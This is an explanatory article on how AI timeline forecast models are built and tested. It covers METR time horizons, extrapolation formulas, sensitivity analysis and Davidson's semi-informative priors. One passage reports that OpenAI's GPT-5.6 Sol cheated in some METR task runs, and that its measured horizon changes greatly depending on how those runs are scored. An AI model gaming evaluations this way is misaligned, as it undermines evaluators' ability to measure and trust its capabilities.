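# Formal models of AI timeline forecasts: how they are built, tested and criticised

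## What a timeline model is and why forecasters write one down

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a defined milestone, such as doing all the programming work at an AI company. A formal timeline model is a set of equations, or a computer program, that turns stated inputs into such a forecast. Forecasters have based these models on the computing power of the human brain, on the number of years AI research has gone without reaching its goal and, since 2025, on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

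A timeline model has a milestone, parameters and a structure. The milestone is the event the forecaster wants to date, and the date depends on exactly how the event is defined. An "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" can fully automate AI research and development, which also requires judging which experiments are worth running. A forecaster could therefore expect the coder in 2028 and the researcher in 2032 without contradiction. The parameters are the model's numerical inputs. Some are measured, like the past growth of computing power. Others are judgements, such as how capable an AI must be before a company could let its programmers go, which nobody has measured. The structure is the set of equations that connect the numbers. Two forecasters can agree on every current measurement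 and still get different dates if one assumes that progress continues at a constant rate and the other assumes that it speeds up.

One input is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company trains with four times as much computation as last year, using new methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown eightfold. Modellers like this measure because it puts bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms on one scale.

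Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up its users' work. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, piloted a way to measure it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic systems, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot compared two AI systems on a single task, so it didn't measure how much either speeds up work compared with using no AI.

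Uplift also differs from the pace of progress, which is how fast AI as a whole improves relative to some past rate. Engineers who write code twice as fast still wait for experiments to finish, and part of progress comes from buying more chips, which faster coding doesn't help with. So the pace of progress rises less than uplift does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. They work at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario.

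### The time horizon and its error bars

The newer models lean most heavily on the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's version of it. They assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), while one of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

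probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is four to six times shorter. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

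As METR has explained, a five-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person five hours. People often misread it as the time the AI spends working alone, but the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

The individual measurements are also very uncertain. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over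 30 hours. On its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Measurement was still a problem in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added to the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

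The human completion times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The measured horizon can also depend on how evaluators treat runs in which the AI cheats. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account of a METR report from June 2026, gives three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are dropped, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three robust.

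The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If tasks of a certain length are unusually easy for AI, every system's horizon will be too high, but the slope of the trend will hardly change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which the analysis could not test for lack of data.

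### The simplest possible model

With a horizon and a doubling time, a forecaster can already write down a complete model:

date = now + T × log2(H*/H0)

H0 is today's horizon, H* is the horizon that the milestone requires, and T is the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm of H*/H0 is the number of doublings needed to get from H0 to H*. For illustration, if H0 = 5 hours, H* = 160 hours (about a month of full-time work) and T = 6 months, the ratio is 32, or five doublings, which would take 30 months. If today is December 2026, the milestone would arrive in June 2029.

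Kwa and colleagues made this kind of extrapolation in their original paper. They forecast that AI would reach a horizon of 167 working hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecaster must also decide what horizon such an AI would have, and no experiment provides that number.

Because H0 is inside a logarithm, large errors in it shift the date only moderately. The two ends of Opus 4.5's interval differ by a factor of eleven, and putting them into the formula, with H* and T as before, gives 18 months and 39 months, a difference of 21 months. T multiplies the logarithm, so each extra month of doubling time adds five months to the date. H* is inside the logarithm too, but forecasters can disagree about it by far more than a factor of eleven.

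Using a logarithm does not protect against every measurement problem either. On the three scorings of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 160-hour milestone is 23 months away, about seven months away or already past. The choice of work also matters. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so someone who put real-work horizons into the formula and changed nothing else would get a wait of 60 months instead of 30. But H* should be reconsidered too, because it has to refer to the same kind of work as H0, and an AI that reliably handles 20 hours of messy office work may be worth more to a company than one that handles 160 hours of tidy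 test problems. Naam also argues that the real-work horizon is growing more slowly, which would lengthen T, and adjusting H* to match H0 cannot offset that.

Now suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both say "2029". Asked for a month, both say June. They seem to agree completely. Both accept that today's horizon is 5 hours, and the rest of their reasoning looks like this:

| | Doubling time T | Required horizon H* | Doublings needed | Arrival | Horizon expected in December 2027 |
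|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 months | 160 hours | 5 | June 2029 | 20 hours |
| Ben | 3 months | 5,120 hours | 10 | June 2029 | 80 hours |

Ana thinks that AI is improving at a moderate speed and that a month-long horizon is enough. Ben thinks it is improving twice as fast and has much further to go, since 5,120 hours is about two and a half years of full-time work. Their dates coincide by accident, and they should react differently to news. If the horizon in December 2027 turns out to be 20 hours, Ana has no reason to move. Ben has eight doublings left, and if he now accepts a six-month doubling time, his date slips to December 2031. If the horizon is 80 hours, Ben stays put, and Ana, with one doubling left at three months, moves up to March 2028. (With error bars as wide as those on Opus 4.5, one measurement might not separate 20 hours from 80. A run of them would do better.)

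They might also disagree about the formula's structure, which assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each took 10% less time than the one before, starting from six months, Ana's five doublings would take about 25 months instead of 30. Past data may not settle which assumption is right. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's figures, finds that four reasonable curves fit the data about equally well but diverge strongly afterwards. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The leading systems are already past that flat range, but the finding is a reason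 not to treat a doubling as a fixed unit of progress.

### Why the output is a distribution

A third forecaster, Carla, cannot decide between Ana and Ben. She gives equal chances to their two doubling times and, independently, to their two required horizons. That makes four equally likely combinations, with waits of 15, 30, 30 and 60 months. Her median wait is 30 months, so she also gives June 2029 as her forecast. But she puts a one in four chance on March 2028 and the same on December 2031, which someone who hears only her median would not know.

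Real models do the same with continuous ranges. The program draws a random value for each parameter from a distribution the modeller chose, computes a date, and repeats this thousands of times. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast. The spread includes the uncertainty the modeller wrote into the parameters, but not uncertainty about whether the equations are right, unless the program also varies the equations. Many forecasters therefore publish the model's output alongside an all-things-considered forecast, which is their final view after adjusting that output by judgement.

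Two forecasts can have nearly the same median and still differ widely on how late AI might arrive. The research group Epoch AI reviewed influential forecasts of general or "transformative" AI as they stood in about 2022. The median was 2039 for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and 2040 for Cotra, but the date by which each gave a 90% chance was 2193 for Metaculus and 2077 for Cotra. The exact years deserve little weight, because Epoch AI filled gaps in its table by fitting a curve and the forecasts did not all define the milestone alike. The difference would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to prepare for a world in which such AI never arrives this century.

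### Stated dates and what a model adds to them

The obvious alternative to a model is to ask experts for a date. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest such survey up to then, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, it gave a 50% chance by 2116.

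The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is strange, because occupations would seem to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science. The question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think harder about specifics. Some respondents may have pictured companies adopting the machines, though the questions were only about feasibility.

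A second effect is harder to explain by differences in definitions. For the same milestone, half the respondents were given fixed years and asked for the probability of arrival by each, while the other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years. Someone with a settled forecast would give equivalent answers either way. For the question about all tasks, the fixed-years wording put the 50% point 34 years away and the fixed-probabilities wording put it 17 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, had already described such an effect. It averaged the two wordings because its authors knew of no clear guidance on which gives more accurate answers, and Grace and colleagues also weighted them equally. The much-quoted 2047 therefore combines two quite different answers. It seems that many respondents had no settled forecast and made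 up a number to suit the question.

A model still involves this kind of guesswork. Whoever picks 160 hours for H* may be just as open to suggestion as a survey respondent, and people dispute whether a weakly supported model is a better guide than none. But a reader can see the guess in the model. If a forecaster gave one date for "all tasks" and another, 69 years later, for "all occupations", the model would need a different H*, or a different equation, for each, and a reader could ask why.

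Forecasters who build models give this openness as their first reason. Without it, the source of a disagreement can be hard to find. In Epoch AI's review, staff weighted forecasts by how far they trusted them. The forecasts from explicit models had a combined median of 2089, and those based on judgement had one of 2045. The source of Ana and Ben's disagreement is clear, but Epoch AI could not tell how much of this difference came from people rejecting the models' methods and how much from people accepting the methods but preferring other inputs.

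Forecasters also write models down because people are bad at combining many considerations in their heads. Suppose a chip shortage would stretch the doubling time from six months to nine, while AI assistance would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Each sounds like a strong argument for changing the forecast date, but together they cancel, because nine months divided by 1.5 is six. The larger models exist mostly to do this kind of calculation with more terms. One of them is the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI taking over its own development.

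The calculations also show which uncertainties affect the forecast most. METR's staff have said they do not know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. In the illustrative model, that difference moves the forecast date by about five months. Raising H*, the horizon required for the milestone, from 160 hours to 5,120 moves the date by 30 months, so a reader who follows only new horizon measurements misses the larger uncertainty.

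Finally, a model commits its author in advance to an interpretation of new data. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than one doubling in the two and a half months between the two releases. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, given its error bars, but concluded with ten months still to go that the forecast had been much too conservative.

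Lifland and colleagues had a similar surprise with a much larger model. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given an acceleration that large by November a probability of under 4%. Forecasters who had named only a year could have said that progress was faster than expected. Having a model also let Lifland and colleagues say how unexpected it was, discard the simulated histories that did not match and compute a new date from the rest. But such an unlikely outcome is also evidence against the model, and they could not establish which part of it was wrong. The new date still depends on the same equations and parameter ranges.

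## How to test whether a model's output responds to its inputs

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or equations change, so modellers can use it to look for weak points before any forecast comes due. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain that modellers often confuse it with uncertainty analysis, which only measures how uncertain the prediction is. A Monte Carlo simulation gives the spread of arrival dates, but without further analysis it doesn't show whether that spread comes from one input or ten.

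The exponential formula, date = now + T × log2(H*/H0), is simple enough to test by hand. Unless stated otherwise, T is 6 months, H0 is 5 hours and H* is 160 hours, which gives a delay of 30 months and puts the milestone in June 2029.

### Changing one input

The most common test is to hold every input at its central value and change one. Raising T by 10% lengthens the delay by 10%, or three months. Doubling H0 shortens it by six months, and doubling H* lengthens it by six. These effects have the expected sign and size, so the formula passes. The test would immediately reveal a misplaced minus sign or a confusion of hours with minutes.

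The test can also reveal odd behaviour that isn't a programming error. METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, although a better record should lengthen it. The few failures on very easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. In the timeline formula, the shorter horizon would delay the milestone by two and a half months.

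The test misses how inputs act together. Cutting T from six months to three saves 15 months if H* is 160 hours, but 30 months if H* is 5,120 hours, so someone who tries the change only at the lower H* sees half the effect it has at the higher one. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows, which *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* set out to prove geometrically. Saltelli and colleagues restate the argument with a cube that has one dimension per input and the central values in the middle. Moving one input to its limit reaches the centre of a face, but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the points the test reaches lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, that sphere fills about half of the cube, and with ten it fills about 0.25%. Some corners may hold combinations that nobody believes, so these figures may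 overstate how much the test misses, but the method is safe only for a model known to be linear.

Modellers keep varying one input at a time because the result is easy to interpret and the program is less likely to crash than when many inputs change together. Saltelli and colleagues consider the crashes useful, because varying every input at once usually reveals an error in the model.

### Trying an absurd value

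If today's horizon were one millisecond, the formula would need 29 doublings instead of five, and the milestone would move from 2029 to 2041, which is a sensible response. When a critic of the AI 2027 model tried 15 nanoseconds, that model's forecast moved far less than one would expect. An extreme input makes a good test because nobody can dispute which way the output should move. With ordinary changes, simulation noise or an argument about error bars can obscure a weak response.

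Testing absurd values also shows what the equations leave out. If the milestone required an AI that could do a million years of human work, the formula would still predict it for 2041, because it includes no limits on growth from money, chips or anything else. Leaving out those limits may not matter much for a milestone of 160 hours.

An equation may be a good approximation near today's values and useless far from them. A failure at extreme values is therefore a reason to repeat the test with plausible ones, such as 2.5 and 10 hours for H0. A pass shows that the output changes with the input, but not that it changes by the right amount.

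### Dividing up the variance

To find out which input contributes most to the spread of dates, the modeller has to vary all of them together. The standard method comes from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. It splits the variance of the output (the average squared distance from its mean) into parts that belong to single inputs and parts that belong to combinations. The first-order Sobol index of an input X_i is

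S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, and E[Y|X_i] is the average output when X_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. The numerator measures how much that average changes as X_i changes, and the denominator is the total variance of Y.

Let the doubling time be 4 or 8 months and the number of doublings 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. The delays in months are:

| | 4 doublings | 6 doublings | Average |
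|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time 4 months | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 32 | 48 | 40 |
| Average | 24 | 36 | 30 |

The four delays differ from the mean of 30 by 14, 6, 2 and 18 months. The average of the squared differences, the variance, is 140. The row averages, 20 and 40, are each 10 months from the mean, so the doubling time explains 10² = 100 of the 140, an index of 71%. The column averages are each 6 months from the mean, so the number of doublings explains 6² = 36, or 26%. The remaining 4, or 3%, comes from the interaction between the two inputs, because two extra doublings add 8 months when each takes four months and 16 months when each takes eight.

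*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R (2022)* describes the index as the expected reduction in variance from fixing the input. If the doubling time is 4 months, the remaining delays are 16 and 24 months, with a variance of 16. If it is 8 months, they are 32 and 48 months, with a variance of 64. Fixing the doubling time leaves an average variance of 40, which is 100 less than the original 140. A forecaster with money for only one study should therefore spend it on the doubling time.

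An input with a low first-order index may still be important, because it may act mainly through interactions with other inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment* (Saltelli, 2015) describes a model of the radiation dose people would receive from buried nuclear waste, in which one of the twelve inputs had a first-order index of about zero but a total index, which includes all its interactions, of 0.49. In the small example above, the total indices are 74% for the doubling time and 29% for the number of doublings. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. Computing both kinds of index for p inputs takes N × (p + 2) model runs, where N is the size of the random sample, according to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026). With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 12,000 runs, which takes little computing time for a formula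 this simple.

The shares of variance also depend on what the forecaster wants to know. Saltelli advises analysing the answer the model is supposed to give, not whatever number the program prints. If the question is whether the milestone arrives within two years, the doubling time explains all of the variance, because both delays at four months per doubling are 24 months or less and both delays at eight months are longer. If the question is whether it arrives within three years, the doubling time, the number of doublings and their interaction each explain a third of the variance. Variance is also a poor summary for someone who cares mostly about the tails, and the variance of the delay cannot be calculated if the milestone never arrives in some runs, because those runs have no finite delay.

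### Replacing an equation

So far the equation itself has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that the horizon follows an S-curve that levels off at 100 hours:

h = 100 / (1 + 19 × 2^(−t/6))

where t is the number of months from now. Today this gives 5 hours, like the exponential. At every date in the past the two curves are within about 5% of each other, which is far less than METR's error bars. A year from now they give 17 and 20 hours. After 30 months the exponential reaches 160 hours, while the S-curve is at 63 and will never get there. The data cannot separate the curves, but one puts the milestone in June 2029 and the other says it won't happen.

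Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve instead of an exponential to METR's measurements of 15 leading systems. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implies that growth was already slowing when they wrote. They also built a model in which the time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying system and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. Its forecasts matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

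Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data better by one measure, but they concede that the comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. The early systems' horizons were only seconds or minutes long, so a curve fitted to the horizon itself can be wrong about them by a large factor and add almost nothing to the total error.

Later measurements are evidence against the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point, and o3, released seven weeks before that point, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be around four hours. Even the lower end of the interval Cotra reported for Opus 4.6 is well above that. In November Kinniment and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as still improving rapidly. But these results don't exclude an S-curve with a much higher ceiling,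 so forecasts are still sensitive to the choice of equation.

Other equations matter much less. METR tried eleven alternatives to the curve that converts an AI's test results into a horizon. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, equivalent to three and a half months in the timeline formula. METR also checked how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The best was a version of the usual curve with the same slope for every AI. A check like this can rank equations within the range of the data, but it can't show which will hold beyond it. The replacement test also covers only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

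A modeller who can't choose between two equations can put both into the simulation. Saltelli suggests adding an input that selects one of them at random. In the worked example, an input that switches between doublings of equal length and doublings that each take 10% less time than the last accounts for about 7% of the variance. The figure is low partly because there are few doublings.

### Running it backwards and reading the code

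A backcast compares a model's output with what has already happened. For example, we can run the exponential formula backwards from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. With a doubling time of six months, it gives about two hours for o3 in April 2025 and 1.5 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019, close to the recorded 110 minutes and 2 seconds.

For Ben, the forecaster with a three-month doubling time, the formula gives 54 minutes for o3 and about a tenth of a millisecond for GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is more than 10,000 times too short. Three months may be the current pace rather than the pace since 2019, but then Ben has to say when the pace changed and why he expects the new one to last.

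A good backcast is weaker evidence for a model than a bad one is against it. If the modeller chose T to fit the same measurements, the backcast will be good even if the model is wrong, and a complicated model can fit almost any history. Saltelli quotes a warning from 1981 that simulation models, "with judicious fiddling", can produce virtually any behaviour. A better test is to fit the model to only the early data and check whether it predicts the rest.

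Backcasts also don't test every input. To find the untested ones in a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller can discard every run that contradicts the historical record and compare the parameters of the surviving runs with those of the discarded ones. For the exponential formula, the surviving runs would have a narrower range of T than the full set, but the same range of H*. No AI has yet reached the milestone, so the record contains no information about H*, the horizon the milestone requires.

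Reading the code shows whether the program uses an input at all. A programmer might type in "5" for the number of doublings while testing the formula and forget to take it out. H0 and H* would still appear in the table of assumptions, but the answer would be June 2029 whatever their values. Changing H0 would reveal that something is wrong, but not whether H0 cancels out, hardly matters or never reaches the calculation. Tracing H0 from the line that reads it to the line that computes the date would show which explanation is right.

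The code may also contain something that is not on any list of inputs. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program for estimating horizons had a penalty on steep curves that METR later considered a mistake. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, or about two months in the timeline formula. Finding that a calculation does not use an input can also be reassuring. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not build exponential growth into them.

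Code can't show whether an input the program uses has a sensible value, or whether it affects the output enough to be worth arguing about. Outsiders can read the code only if the modeller publishes it.

### Two opposite faults

These tests can reveal an output that hardly responds to an input that ought to matter, though deciding which inputs ought to matter takes judgement. The exponential formula responds only moderately to H0, which is right if growth is exponential, because an AI with half the horizon is only one doubling behind. But if no plausible change in today's capabilities would move the forecast, measurements of those capabilities are not evidence for it, even if the modeller displays them prominently.

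The opposite fault is an output that depends mainly on a number nobody can measure. The manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. A British transport model requires a guess at how many passengers will travel in each car three decades ahead. The US Department of Energy's model of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which made the size of the rest of the model irrelevant.

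The required horizon H* has the same role in the exponential formula. Even a perfect measurement of H0 would not determine whether the milestone requires a horizon of 160 hours or 5,120 hours. In the AI Futures Model, this role belongs to d, the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to that of the one before.

This isn't necessarily the modeller's mistake, since when a milestone arrives may depend on something unknown. But a single headline date then mostly reflects the modeller's guess about H*, so a table of dates for different values of H* would be more informative.

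### When inputs are linked

Changing T alone assumes that the other inputs stay fixed. Ana combined a six-month doubling time with five doublings, and Ben combined three months with ten. If Ben's reasons for the two numbers are unrelated, then changing his doubling time to six months correctly gives a delay of 60 months. But if both numbers refer to tidy test problems, switching to messier work could both lengthen T and reduce the number of doublings, and his date might not move. Carla, who drew the two numbers independently, got delays from 15 to 60 months. If she had kept each forecaster's two numbers together, every run would have given 30 months.

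In the worked example, linking the two inputs changes the variance of the delay even though each input keeps the same range. When the inputs are independent, the variance is 140. If the longer doubling time always comes with the larger number of doublings, the only possible delays are 16 and 48 months, and the variance is 256. If it always comes with the smaller number, the delays are 24 and 32 months, and the variance is 16. With either link, knowing one input determines the other, so both have a first-order index of 100% and the indices no longer split the variance between the inputs.

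Horizon data contain links like this, since the choice of tasks can affect both H0 and T. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it noted that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks were included. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI horizons by 28 to 47%. Raising H0 alone by that much brings the milestone forward by two to three months. But if H* refers to projects timed in the same way, it should rise by the same percentage, which would leave the ratio of the two, and therefore the date, unchanged.

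Links can also change which input looks most important. Saltelli reports that the top-ranked input in the nuclear waste model fell to third place once seven pairs of inputs were correlated. When inputs are linked, the variance removed by fixing one depends on which others the analyst has already fixed, so there is no unique way to divide the variance among them. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices? (2020)* describes one remedy, which is to group linked inputs and compute a single index for the group. A modeller without data on the strength of a link can at least run the model with and without it.

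### Narrow answers from narrow ranges

Suppose a forecaster in the worked example becomes more confident and replaces the doubling times of 4 and 8 months with 5.5 and 6.5. The delays then range from 22 to 39 months instead of 16 to 48. The doubling time's share of the variance drops from 71% to 15%, and the number of doublings becomes the dominant input, at 85%. If the forecaster had no new evidence, the narrower forecast and the new ranking of inputs result only from the added confidence.

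Saltelli and colleagues found this problem in an early COVID-19 forecast of 510,000 deaths in Britain if the government did nothing. The published range, 410,000 to 550,000, came from varying a single parameter. In their manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying everything uncertain at once, including the equations, and warn that the range of predictions is often much wider than the modellers first claimed. When three of them did this for forecasts of how much farmland will need irrigation, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

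Modellers may narrow their input ranges until the output looks more useful, because a wide output range can be unwelcome to whoever asked for the forecast. The economist Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli quotes, proposed calling a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. Readers of a timeline forecast should therefore look at the input ranges before the output range, especially any input that has no range. A parameter that the modeller entered as one fixed number adds nothing to the spread and has a Sobol index of zero, however strongly the forecast date depends on it.

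## Davidson's semi-informative priors: forecasting from how long AGI has not arrived

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, using almost no facts about AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of AI, published the report in March 2021. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field of AI began at Dartmouth in 1956 with general machine intelligence as a central aim, and nobody had achieved it by the end of 2020. Davidson imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned once a year how much research and computation had gone into AI, and that the goal was still unmet. He then asked what chance of success this person should expect in the years ahead.

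### From a run of failures to a probability

Davidson began with a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen before. The rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the next trial's chance of success is 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, n is 64, so AGI had a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036, the forecast date Davidson used throughout.

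Applied in 1956, the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. These probabilities are too high, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also rises to 99% if a trial is a month instead of a year, and a forecast shouldn't depend on that choice.

Davidson's remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial, p, instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. Let q be the true but unknown chance that any one trial produces AGI. A Beta distribution describes the uncertainty about q, with a density proportional to

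q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b work like successes and failures that the forecaster has already seen before the first real trial, so Davidson calls them virtual successes and virtual failures. The mean of the distribution is a/(a + b), and this is p. A real trial fails with probability 1 − q, so by Bayes' rule n failures multiply the density by (1 − q)^n. The result is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b and a mean of a/(a + b + n). Davidson mostly sets a to 1. Then 1 + b equals 1/p, and

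chance of success on the next trial = 1/(n + 1/p)

To get the chance of success within the next k trials, we multiply together the chances that each one fails and subtract the product from 1. Nearly everything in the product cancels, which leaves

chance of success within k trials = k/(n + k + 1/p − 1)

At the end of 2021 there had been 65 failures, with 15 years left until the end of 2036. Davidson counted to the end of 2020, which gives 64 failures and 16 years left. The table shows both results, along with the chance that someone using the same p in 1956 should have given to AGI arriving by 2020.

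| First-trial probability p | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2021 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 (Davidson) | AGI by 2020, from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 39% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19% | 20% | 98% |

The formula reproduces Davidson's figures, and the small differences between the two columns come from one more year without AGI. Davidson's best guess for p is 1/300, and the forecast for 2036 is roughly 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) incorrectly gives 4% as the best guess for p. Entering that value in the formula would raise the forecast to about 15%.

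### Where p comes from

When a = 1 and p = 1/300, there is an even chance of success within the first 299 years. Davidson arrived at 1/300 by comparing AGI with four groups of past or hoped-for achievements.

Davidson gives the most weight to a comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his more cautious estimate gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to a first-year probability of 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson gets an upper limit of 1/130 from these by counting only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions and assuming that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly. A third comparison, with other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing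 in 2020, suggests a limit of about 1/100, since a higher value would predict implausibly many breakthroughs. The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 of these each year, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could differ from his estimate by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Varying the estimate by that factor alone gives forecasts for 2036 from 1.6% to 8.9%.

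### What counts as a trial

Switching from years to months doesn't distort the forecast as long as p shrinks to match, but measuring effort instead of time changes it considerably because effort has grown unusually fast in AI.

In the second version of the model, each 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI is a trial. Davidson assumes that each 1% advance in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI, and a standard economic model of research implies that each such advance comes with a fixed percentage increase in total research. Counting every researcher-year as a trial would be odd, because even if the number of researchers grew exponentially for a thousand years without success, the model would give AGI as high a chance as ever of arriving the following year.

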